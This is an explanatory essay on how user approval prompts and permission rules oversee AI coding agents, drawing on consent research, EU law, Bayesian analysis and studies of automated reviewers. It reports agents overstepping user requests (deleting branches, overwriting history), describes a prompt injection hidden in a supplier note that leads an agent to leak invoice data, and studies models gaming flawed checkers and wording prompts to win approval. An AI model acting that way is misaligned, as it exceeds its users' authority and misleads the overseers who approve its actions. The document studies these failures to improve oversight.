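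People also showed signs of fatigue. They clicked through the most common type of identity error more often and faster than other types. Of those who ignored Chrome's identity warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds.

Technical skill may not make people much more likely to heed warnings. Linux users ignored Firefox's fake-site warning 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux doesn't protect people who type a password into a fake site. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise. But the people who approve coding agents' commands are often confident and technical, and that doesn't guarantee they are careful.

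### The same preferences behind different buttons

Cookie banners offer a cleaner test of how design affects answers, because researchers can randomly assign which design people see. The groups then have the same preferences on average, so a difference in their answers must come from the banner.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German online shop. One experiment, with 14,135 visitors, varied only the position of the notice, and visitors were most likely to respond when it was at the lower left of the screen. Another, with more than 36,000 visitors, varied the number of choices and whether the design highlighted or preselected acceptance. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting and preselection also had a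 large effect.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) used a browser extension to insert eight consent notice designs into the pages that 40 people visited. Removing the opt-out button from the notice's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed controls there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Blocking the page with the notice made no difference. Bielova (2022), in *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns*, notes that the participants were mostly students at a US university and knew the study was about web tracking. The study by Utz and colleagues is stronger on both counts because it observed real customers visiting a real shop, although only about half of them interacted with the notice.

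The largest recent experiment in ordinary browsing finds smaller effects for some of these tricks. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited people in the United States to install an extension that displayed one of six banners on each new site and enforced their choices where it could. With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies in 61% of their choices during a week of normal browsing. Hiding "reject all" behind an extra click cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points in normal browsing and 17.8 points on sites the researchers told people to visit. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other options raised it by less than 2. Bielova had warned that Americans have less experience of these banners than Europeans. In a 2026 version of the paper, Lin reports a follow-up survey in which European and US participants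 had similar privacy attitudes. This slightly eases that concern, but the survey didn't test whether Europeans react to the designs in the same way.

An extra click mattered here, but it did little to stop people from ignoring browser warnings in Akhawe and Felt's study. This is probably because people who ignore a warning really want to see the page, while people who would prefer fewer cookies may not care enough to open a menu. A user who has doubts about an agent's command but is eager to finish the task is probably closer to the cookie case, so even a little extra effort to refuse could lead them to approve commands they would rather have refused.

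A design that steers people towards accepting may seem to have no effect when nearly everyone already accepts. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021), Graßl and colleagues found that nudges towards agreement changed few people's answers, since many agreed to everything. When they reversed the nudges to favour privacy, about ten times as many people changed their answers between designs. The researchers suspect that years of banners had conditioned people to agree. If a product team changes an approval prompt and the approval rate stays at 97%, the wording may still matter.

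Many people don't answer consent dialogs. One study cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026) found that 68% of visitors ignored or closed a cookie banner and only 0.4% opened the detailed settings. In another survey cited there, 33% of people said they customise their choices. Closing a banner is also hard to interpret. Farronato and colleagues found that 52% of their participants believed it meant rejecting cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance. RLinf's code-completion tool has a similar problem because it counts a long pause as a refusal.

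Farronato and colleagues also have some evidence against a simple fatigue explanation. They showed half of the participants at most one banner every ten minutes and the other half at most one an hour, and found no significant difference in what people chose. However, agents typically prompt more often than once every ten minutes, and people who have stopped reading may keep choosing the same option.

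### Approving a step and approving its effect

An attentive user can understand a permission prompt and still approve something they have forbidden. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice data into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient, the file name is ordinary, and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

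The user authorised sending the file, but it would be odd to say they authorised sending the invoice data. For a Yes to cover the exact action, the program must run what the prompt displayed, without changing the command or its targets afterwards, which software can check. The prompt must also show the user which things the action will affect and where those things came from, which is much harder.

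No prompt can show in advance whether the user would also endorse the result. That evidence has to come later, for example when the user sees the list of deleted branches and either moves on or asks for one back. Silence is weak evidence because the user may not find out for weeks that `tax-2025` was deleted.

### What EU data protection law counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. "Freely given" means the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. "Specific" means they agree to a particular purpose, so a company can't bundle several purposes together. "Informed" means the company has told them who will use their data and why, in language they can follow. "Unambiguous" means they make a statement or take a clear positive action, so silence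 and inactivity don't count. The company must be able to show that the person consented, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the last of the four requirements to pre-ticked boxes in its *Planet49* ruling of October 2019. Planet49's entry form for an online lottery in Germany had a pre-ticked box that allowed advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody could tell whether the user had read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies, and that websites must tell users how long cookies last and whether other companies can access them.

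The legal standard overlaps with the six claims but mostly concerns what the company did. For instance, it requires clear information but doesn't test whether a particular person understood it. Bielova found that data protection authorities had rarely used experiments on users as evidence in their decisions. A banner can therefore meet the standard even though many people who click on it have read none of it.

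The law also distinguishes agreement from a good outcome. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, among policies that ask people separately on each site, US consumers would do best under one that displays every option clearly and treats closing the banner as acceptance. Most people accept cookies anyway, so this default gives the majority what they would have chosen, but it would not be consent under the reasoning in *Planet49*.

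All of this concerns a person's agreement to the use of data about them, which is different from permission for an agent to act. Whether the user with the old branches may authorise a change to a shared server depends on their role in the team and their employer's rules. The user's GDPR consent couldn't settle what happens to a colleague's work. Approving the deletion also doesn't give a company consent to train a model on the user's data, just as entering the lottery didn't give consent to cookies. A company that trains on personal data unless users opt out would need one of the GDPR's legal grounds other than consent, such as a legitimate interest that the users' own interests don't override.

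### What the EU AI Act asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more relevant to supervising an agent. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

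An approval prompt could be part of such a design, since it lets someone stop an action. But because the Act mentions automation bias, it is hard to argue that a button is enough if people press it by habit. The Act sets no minimum number of dangerous actions a reviewer should catch and no maximum number of prompts, so regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as effective.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date. It is now 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent that tidies up branches would probably not count as high-risk even then.

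## How much evidence one approval carries

Even a careless reviewer's approval is some evidence that an action is safe, as long as the reviewer refuses dangerous actions more often than safe ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the strength of that evidence.

### What a Yes and a No do to a 1% risk

Suppose that 1% of the actions an agent proposes are dangerous. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. If a user approves 97% of safe actions, Bayes' rule gives:

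P(dangerous | Yes) = (0.864 × 0.01) / (0.864 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.99) ≈ 0.89%

P(dangerous | No) = (0.136 × 0.01) / (0.136 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4%

If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, the user would approve about 969 requests, including eight or nine of the dangerous ones. A Yes therefore barely changes the estimated chance that a request is dangerous, while a No more than quadruples it. Both answers are weaker evidence late in a session, when the testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands.

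| Catch rate | Risk before the click | After a Yes | After a No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 1% | 0.86% | 5.4% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 1% | 0.98% | 1.7% |

The 97% stands in for the rate at which the testers approved safe commands, which Anthropic hasn't published. It comes from production use, so it describes different people doing different work. It also covers all prompts, not only the safe ones, but that hardly matters if dangerous commands are rare. If the testers approved 99% of safe commands, a No would raise the risk to 12%, while a Yes would only lower it to 0.87%. If they approved 86.4% of safe commands, their clicks would carry no information. The figure for a Yes is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for a No could be far off.

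For comparison, auto mode's classifier has an 89% catch rate and blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions. Its permission would lower a 1% risk to 0.11%, and a block would raise the same 1% risk to 69%.

Each Yes multiplies the odds of danger by 0.864/0.97, or 0.89, so six approvals would halve the odds if they came from people whose mistakes were independent. At the late-session catch rate, halving the odds would take about 33 approvals. Six approvals from one user are much weaker evidence than six independent ones, because someone who can't read shell commands will tend to miss the same danger every time.

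Refusals carry more evidence than approvals here because this user seldom refuses anything. If c is the catch rate and f is the share of safe actions the user refuses, a No multiplies the odds of danger by c/f and a Yes divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − c). If c exceeds f, a No is stronger evidence than a Yes when c + f is below 1, and weaker when it is above 1. For the testers, c + f is about 0.17. For a strict reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous actions and refuses 30% of safe ones, it is 1.25, and a Yes divides the odds by 14 while a No only triples them.

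Plan approval might be closer to the second case. Users reject 39% of plans. If they reject safe plans at about that rate, a Yes would be stronger evidence than a No if they rejected more than 61% of dangerous plans. The share of dangerous plans they reject is unknown.

This stronger evidence still doesn't prove that a refused action is dangerous. If 4.4% of refused actions are dangerous, a developer who trained an agent to treat them all as dangerous would be teaching it something false about 96% of the time.

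### What else the user could have clicked

The calculation so far treats a click as a noisy report on whether an action is dangerous. But the user is choosing between the options on the prompt, and the evidence in a choice depends on what the other options were. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general model of this for robots that learn from people. The probability that a person picks option c from the set of options C is

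P(c | r, C) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here r(c) is how much the person values what the robot will do if they pick c, and β is how reliably they pick the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for raters' picks. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the choice to what the person values.

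The model covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over doing nothing, so the robot can infer that they would rather it stop than do what it was about to do.

Suppose an agent proposes the branch deletion, and the user is equally likely to want `tax-2025` gone or kept. These invented values describe the two kinds of user:

| Outcome | Value if the user wants it gone | Value if the user wants it kept |
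|---|---|---|
| Delete every matching branch | 3 | 1 |
| Delete all except `tax-2025` | 1 | 3 |
| Abandon the clean-up | 0 | 0 |

If the prompt offers only Yes and No, and No means abandoning the task, then with β = 1 the first user clicks Yes 95% of the time and the second 73%. A Yes raises the probability that the user wants `tax-2025` deleted, but only from 50% to 57%. If the command and the users' wishes stay the same but the prompt also lets the user remove a branch from the list, the first user clicks Yes 84% of the time and the second 11%, so a Yes raises the probability to 88%.

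A training system can easily get this wrong, because a log that shows only "approved" doesn't record the user's other options. Suppose the system assumes that the prompt had an edit option when it didn't. A user who wants to keep `tax-2025` still clicks Yes 73% of the time, because refusing would mean giving up on the clean-up. After three of these clicks, the system would put the probability that the user wants it deleted at 99.8%. Refusals wouldn't correct the mistake, because under the system's assumption, users who want to keep `tax-2025` refuse as often as users who want it deleted.

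Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys the expensive peanuts because they never noticed the cheap ones, and a robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging. In simulated grid worlds, the researchers measured how much worse a robot did when it was wrong about the person's options. If it wrongly assumed that the person could have chosen the best option, the average loss was 0.23. If it also left out options that the person did have, the average loss was 2.06, and in the worst cases it inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so a few very bad cases account for the high average. These figures wouldn't carry over to approval prompts, but the worst combination of errors could occur there. A training system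 would make both errors if it compared the approved deletion with safer deletions that the prompt never offered, and ignored that the real alternative was to abandon the task.

A system can also be wrong about β. A user who clicks Yes without reading isn't choosing by value, and a system that assumes they are will mistake the habit for a preference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that tiny errors in the assumed model of a person can produce large errors in the inferred reward. This result is about learning from demonstrations. Under an extra assumption about how people behave, however, better models reliably lead to better inferences.

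The user's expectations also matter. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. A user who has come to expect clumsy commands might therefore approve one that they would refuse from a better agent.

### When errors average out

Some mistakes matter less as clicks accumulate. Suppose that every action is either acceptable or dangerous, that the chance of a wrong click depends only on which it is, and that each mistake is independent of the others. If θ is the share of acceptable actions, the expected approval rate is

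p = 0.97 × θ + 0.864 × (1 − θ) = 0.864 + 0.106 × θ

An agent whose actions are acceptable 90% of the time would get 95.9% approval, and one at 80% would get 94.9%, so a ten-point difference in acceptability shrinks to a one-point difference in approval. With enough clicks, the random variation still becomes small enough to show which agent is better.

Random errors can be surprisingly harmless when the aim is only to sort things into two classes. In a test by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a standard classifier scored 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% after the researchers had flipped 40% of the labels at random. Those flips were equally common in both directions, though, which is not true of approvals. For unequal rates, they give a correction to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce when a prediction disagrees with a label:

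ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ(−y)) × ℓ(t, y) − ρ(y) × ℓ(t, −y)] / [1 − ρ(y) − ρ(−y)]

Here t is the model's prediction, y is the recorded label, −y is the opposite label, ℓ is the ordinary loss, and ρ(y) is the chance that an example with true label y is mislabeled in the data. For approvals, ρ is 0.03 for acceptable actions and 0.864 for dangerous ones. The corrected loss for a Yes is 1.28 times the loss for the label "acceptable" minus 0.28 times the loss for "dangerous". For a No, it is 9.15 times the loss for "dangerous" minus 8.15 times the loss for "acceptable". Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss the true labels would give. The method requires the two flip rates to sum to less than 1, and here they sum to 0.894.

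The same idea gives an estimate of the share of acceptable actions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to correct the scores that AI judges give to other models' answers. With the approval figures, the formula is

estimated θ = (observed approval rate − 0.864) / 0.106

This is right on average, but dividing by such a small number multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 0.864 − 0.03)², or about 89. Comparing the result with an estimate from correct labels requires multiplying again by the ratio of the two label variances, p(1 − p) / θ(1 − θ). If 99% of actions are acceptable, that ratio is about 3, and the variance is 271 times as large as with correct labels. A developer would need about 271,000 clicks to learn as much as from 1,000 correctly checked actions. At the late-session catch rate, the factor of 89 becomes 2,500.

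All of this assumes that the developer knows the error rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck for using such corrections in practice. The estimate is very sensitive to them. Suppose that 99% of an agent's actions are acceptable, and the developer assumes that users approve 97% of those. If users actually approve 96%, the formula estimates that 90% of actions are acceptable. If they approve 98%, it gives an impossible 108%. Checking more actions to measure the approval rate reduces this error only slowly. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, if the developer estimated the 97% from 1,000 checked actions, the estimated share of acceptable actions would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, however many clicks the developer collected.

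Random errors mostly slow learning for an agent trained by reinforcement. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training in which an automatic checker makes random mistakes. The key quantity is the share of good outputs the checker accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts, which for approvals is again 0.97 − 0.864 = 0.106. The analysis predicts that a model still improves while this difference is positive, makes no progress at zero and gets worse below it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such mistakes, Gupta and Joshi (2026) agree that random errors mainly slow learning, but add that they can lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed.

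People's errors are unlikely to be purely random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human judgements of AI outputs and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If most raters lean the same way, adding more raters measures their shared bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

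### Errors an agent can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Among correct answers, or among incorrect ones, random errors are equally likely whatever the question or answer, while systematic errors are more likely for some questions or answers than for others. A systematic error is exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

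Researchers trained models on arithmetic problems using a program that checked the answers, then altered the program so that it also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code and then make up the result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% under an accurate checker. Moderate random errors in the checker mostly delayed learning.

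The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how much damage its errors would do. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because the model learned to shift its answers toward that side.

An agent can affect the error rate because it often writes the description in the approval prompt and influences when the prompt appears and how much a single command does. Since the testers missed more of the dangerous commands late in a session, training that rewards approval could teach an agent to leave its riskiest actions until then, even if the agent never intended to.

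The correction for random flips fails here because the flip rates are no longer fixed. For example, it would fail if a developer compared an agent that describes its actions plainly with one that describes them vaguely, and corrected both approval rates using the plain agent's flip rates.

| | Plain descriptions | Vague descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are acceptable | 90% | 80% |
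| Approval of acceptable actions | 97% | 97% |
| Approval of dangerous actions | 86.4% | 95% |
| Overall approval rate | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| Corrected estimate of acceptable share | 90% | 96% |

The vague agent appears six points better even though it is actually ten points worse. With 1,000 clicks for each agent, the margin of error on that lead is about 16 points, so a careful developer would draw no conclusion. With 100,000 clicks each, the margin is 1.6 points, and the developer would confidently pick the worse agent.

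AI judges have shown a similar problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, using other models to mark the answers. The judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler also shows that weak judges make this worse, because the correction divides any mismatch in error rates, like the approval rate itself, by a small number, which is 0.106 for the testers.

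Correcting for wrong labels can fail even when the average error rates are known exactly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which this happened because the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. They found no test of these corrections against errors that a model can exploit. Natarajan and colleagues had left errors that depend on the example, or that an adversary chooses, to future work.

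A model doesn't always learn to exploit a systematic error. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, weak software tests let some bad programs through, but over 800 training steps the model didn't learn to write more of them. Training can reinforce an output that exploits an error only after the model has produced one. This seems likely to happen with wording, because an agent keeps writing new descriptions and some will get more approvals than others. But nearly all of this evidence comes from automatic checkers on maths and code, and people might notice a pattern that a program would keep accepting.

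A developer could measure the error rates separately for each agent, as Fiedler recommends, by having someone properly check a sample of its actions. But the agent's wording keeps changing during training, so the developer would have to keep checking new samples. Since 1,000 checked actions can provide as much evidence as 271,000 clicks, it might be simpler to estimate the share of acceptable actions from the samples alone.

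## How approvals become standing permissions

An approval can govern later actions as soon as the user gives it, without any change to the model. The program around the agent can save the answer as a rule or apply it for the rest of the session. The answer can also stay in the conversation record, where an automated reviewer may later treat it as consent. Some research systems use a person's past answers to predict the next one. Each of these methods has to settle which later actions the answer covers, and the user often has little say in that.

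### One answer, many commands

When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests with `npm test`, the prompt shown in Anthropic's documentation includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The user has seen one command, but the asterisk means the answer also approves that command with anything added after it. Even `npm test` alone can do something different later, because it runs whatever test script the project contains at the time.

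Smartphones have long worked in a similar way. Android and iOS ask the first time an app requests a type of data, such as location, and apply the answer to all its later requests. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) put a modified version of Android on people's phones and asked them once a day whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. For the 131 people who took part for at least 20 days, the first answer about an app and a type of data matched later answers about 84% of the time. Apps requested sensitive data roughly every six seconds, so an error rate of 15% would mean about 2,000 wrong decisions per person per day.

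The first request can also be a poor sample of what follows. Wijesekera and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. An app might begin by checking which location services the phone has, and the user's Yes also lets it read their location. Similarly, a user who saves a rule for `git push *` after an ordinary upload also lets the agent delete branches.

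A grant for one session expires sooner but can cover more. Salerno and colleagues note that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex both let users approve actions for a session or longer. Claude Code's broadest grant is bypass mode, which runs actions without prompts, although Anthropic says "deny" rules still apply.

Users can also activate rules that someone else wrote. A project's files may contain "allow" rules from teammates or from whoever sent the project. In the agent software that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes, these rules take effect once the user says they trust the folder. That one click can approve commands the user has never seen.

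### Why a Python rule permits almost everything

Many Claude Code users approve more than single commands. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one "allow" rule for shell commands by hand. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as `python:*`, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of those with rules, about half of that group did, or a quarter of all users. Separately, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

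After approving a Python script that counts the lines in a file, a user might write a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`. The rule checks only that first word, and `python` can run any script, including one that deletes files, sends data over the network or starts other commands such as `git`. Unless a sandbox limits what the script can reach, the rule is almost as broad as one that allows every shell command.

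The more carefully a user was reading prompts, the more protection a broad rule removes. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, so lowering that to zero is a small loss for users like them, but the loss is large for someone who reads each command. Fewer prompts could even help less careful users if they paid more attention to the remaining ones, but a rule that allows all Python commands removes some of the prompts that most deserve attention.

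Anthropic wrote in March that Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest permission rules, which allow any shell command, any script for an interpreter, or the "run" commands of package managers. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the reviewing model. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, remain in force. Anthropic concedes that any list of rules to drop will be incomplete. The rule `git push *`, for example, is too broad even though it doesn't allow arbitrary programs.

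### How an automated reviewer reads consent

In auto mode, a reviewer model works out what the user has already agreed to. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. The reviewer checks each action against more than 20 rules about what to block, looks for exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By this standard, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

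The reviewer still missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach in the March test, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer read too much into something the user had said or approved. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the branch's history on the server, which the request didn't mention. In other cases the reviewer relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session.

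These are mistakes about the scope of consent. Someone who approves deleting one branch has authorised that deletion, and may or may not want the next branch deleted. Someone who asks for a tidier pull request has accepted some ways of tidying it, but not necessarily all of them. In both cases, the user's words or clicks are evidence of what they want, but don't show whether they would accept an action with wider effects.

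The reviewer can't ignore this evidence. Anthropic tried a version that was shown only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

The same trade-off appears between the reviewer's two stages. The fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the overreach and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage, which reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged, cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. So more than half of the misses were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second cleared.

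A related problem arises when one agent delegates a task to another. The first agent's instructions take the place of a user's message, so the whole task looks authorised to anyone reviewing the second agent. Anthropic therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it is still clear that an agent, not the user, chose it.

Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix for the scope problem whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the reviewer should never approve. Users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A hard deny avoids the question of scope for some of the worst actions, but it wouldn't suit branch deletions, which people often want.

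### When users write the rules themselves

Rules that users write in advance might solve the problem, since users set the scope themselves. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Yan registered the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data in August 2026.

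All participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, calendar and travel tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach. The participants worked under one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- With automated review, 44 people answered prompts for ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. A model had cleared the other eight in advance.
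- With their own rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

The group with rules blocked 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% under per-action approval and 54% under automated review. After statistical adjustment, the gap with per-action approval was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions still ran in every group.

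Yan had also expected rules to save time and to match people's earlier preferences more closely than automated review did, but neither prediction held up. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people spent time setting them, and the remaining saving of about 13 seconds could easily be due to chance.

Assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned at the start, however, the gap between the rules group and the per-action approval group was 25 points. Only 16 of them were in the rules group, so that estimate is less precise.

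Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through, which left 199 prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, which made up about 90% of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% under per-action approval and 46% under automated review. Selection explains part of the difference, because people with rules saw no prompts for categories they had ruled out. But it can't explain the whole gap with per-action approval, because they still approved 54% of the overreach if all 46 actions handled by their rules count as refusals. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't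 ask for their reasons, and this part of the analysis was exploratory. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The approval rates for the seven actions varied widely.

| Overreaching action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
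| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

In every group, people were most likely to approve the call to the airport, which costs nothing and obviously helps with the trip. They were least likely to approve the public post, which does little for the user and tells strangers that the user is away. People seem most likely to approve overreach when it looks helpful. But the actions also differ in price, privacy and how easily someone could undo them, so seven examples aren't enough to isolate the effect of looking helpful.

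Approving the call may not be a mistake. Nobody asked for it, but many people would probably agree to it if they clearly understood its effects. Excluding the call, the approval rates are 61% for people with their own rules and 32% under per-action approval, so the gap doesn't depend on it.

Some of the other approvals are harder to reconcile with the answers participants gave about similar actions before the simulated day. In the rules group, "ask" rules led to 56 prompts for overreach of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never do. Participants approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people did this at least once. They may have had good reasons to change their minds when they saw the actual case, but a system that learned from their clicks would record only the approvals.

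People had understandable reasons to prefer "ask". A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach and no necessary actions, but people couldn't have known that in advance, and only ten of the 35 chose it. The categories were also broad. Someone might be happy to spend $35 on the airport ride they requested but not $25 on a lounge pass, and one rule had to cover both. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% of practitioners likewise refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

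Users of Claude Code often write much broader rules, but after seeing many real prompts. Yan's participants wrote theirs before the assistant had done anything, for a simulation with no real money or data at stake. Yan suggests a system could detect repeated approvals of similar actions, such as messages to the same person, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm.

### Predicting the next answer

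A system can also skip the confirmation and predict what the user would say. Wijesekera and colleagues trained a model on their participants' answers. Its inputs were the type of data, whether the app was visible on the screen, which other app the person was using, and how they had answered similar requests. The model was based on other people's answers at first, and the person's own were then added. After 12 prompts, it predicted later answers with 96.8% accuracy, compared with about 84% for repeating the first answer.

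Much of that accuracy comes from people who nearly always give the same answer. Wijesekera and colleagues classed 53% of participants as "Defaulters", who allowed or denied more than 90% of requests. The rest, the "Contextuals", considered factors such as whether the app was visible. An earlier version of the model, which was 92% accurate overall, predicted the Defaulters' answers with 99% accuracy and the Contextuals' with 75%. Denying a request also had no effect on the phone, and Wijesekera and colleagues expect that some of those who denied everything would have become more selective if their apps had stopped working.

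In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with various tools. A language model then predicted each person's other decisions. Its prompt included the person's past decisions, along with recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. The model learned about each person from the prompt, with no change to its weights.

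The model was 85.1% accurate overall and 94.4% accurate on the quarter of cases where it was most confident. With no history for a person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%. People chose to share in 69% of the decisions in the test data, so always predicting "share" would have been more accurate than the model with no history. The full model would also have shared data in 15% of the cases where the person had refused. These figures cover only answers of "always" or "never", not one-time decisions, which may well be harder to predict.

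A model that predicted these answers perfectly and acted on them would still share unnecessary data, because participants often agreed to share it. They agreed 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed the data, and 38% of the time even when they recognised that it didn't.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a prototype coding agent of the same name that turns approvals directly into fewer prompts. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size and sensitivity of the change and how often the user has approved or denied similar actions. It updates the features' weights after every decision. In their demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 run silently and appear only in a summary at the end of the session. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 run with a note for later inspection, and only those below 0.20 produce a prompt. Five approvals of changes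 to a file can lower the threshold for that file in future sessions, and three denials can raise it.

The evidence for Hedwig is thin. Shukla and colleagues tested it on two programming tasks with 11 file changes, using invented decision histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. For the cautious developer, Hedwig prompted for all four changes that a judge model marked as needing a prompt, plus two others. For the permissive developer, it prompted four times, although the judge model marked no changes as needing a prompt. They haven't yet tested Hedwig with real users.

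### What a system learns from habitual clicks

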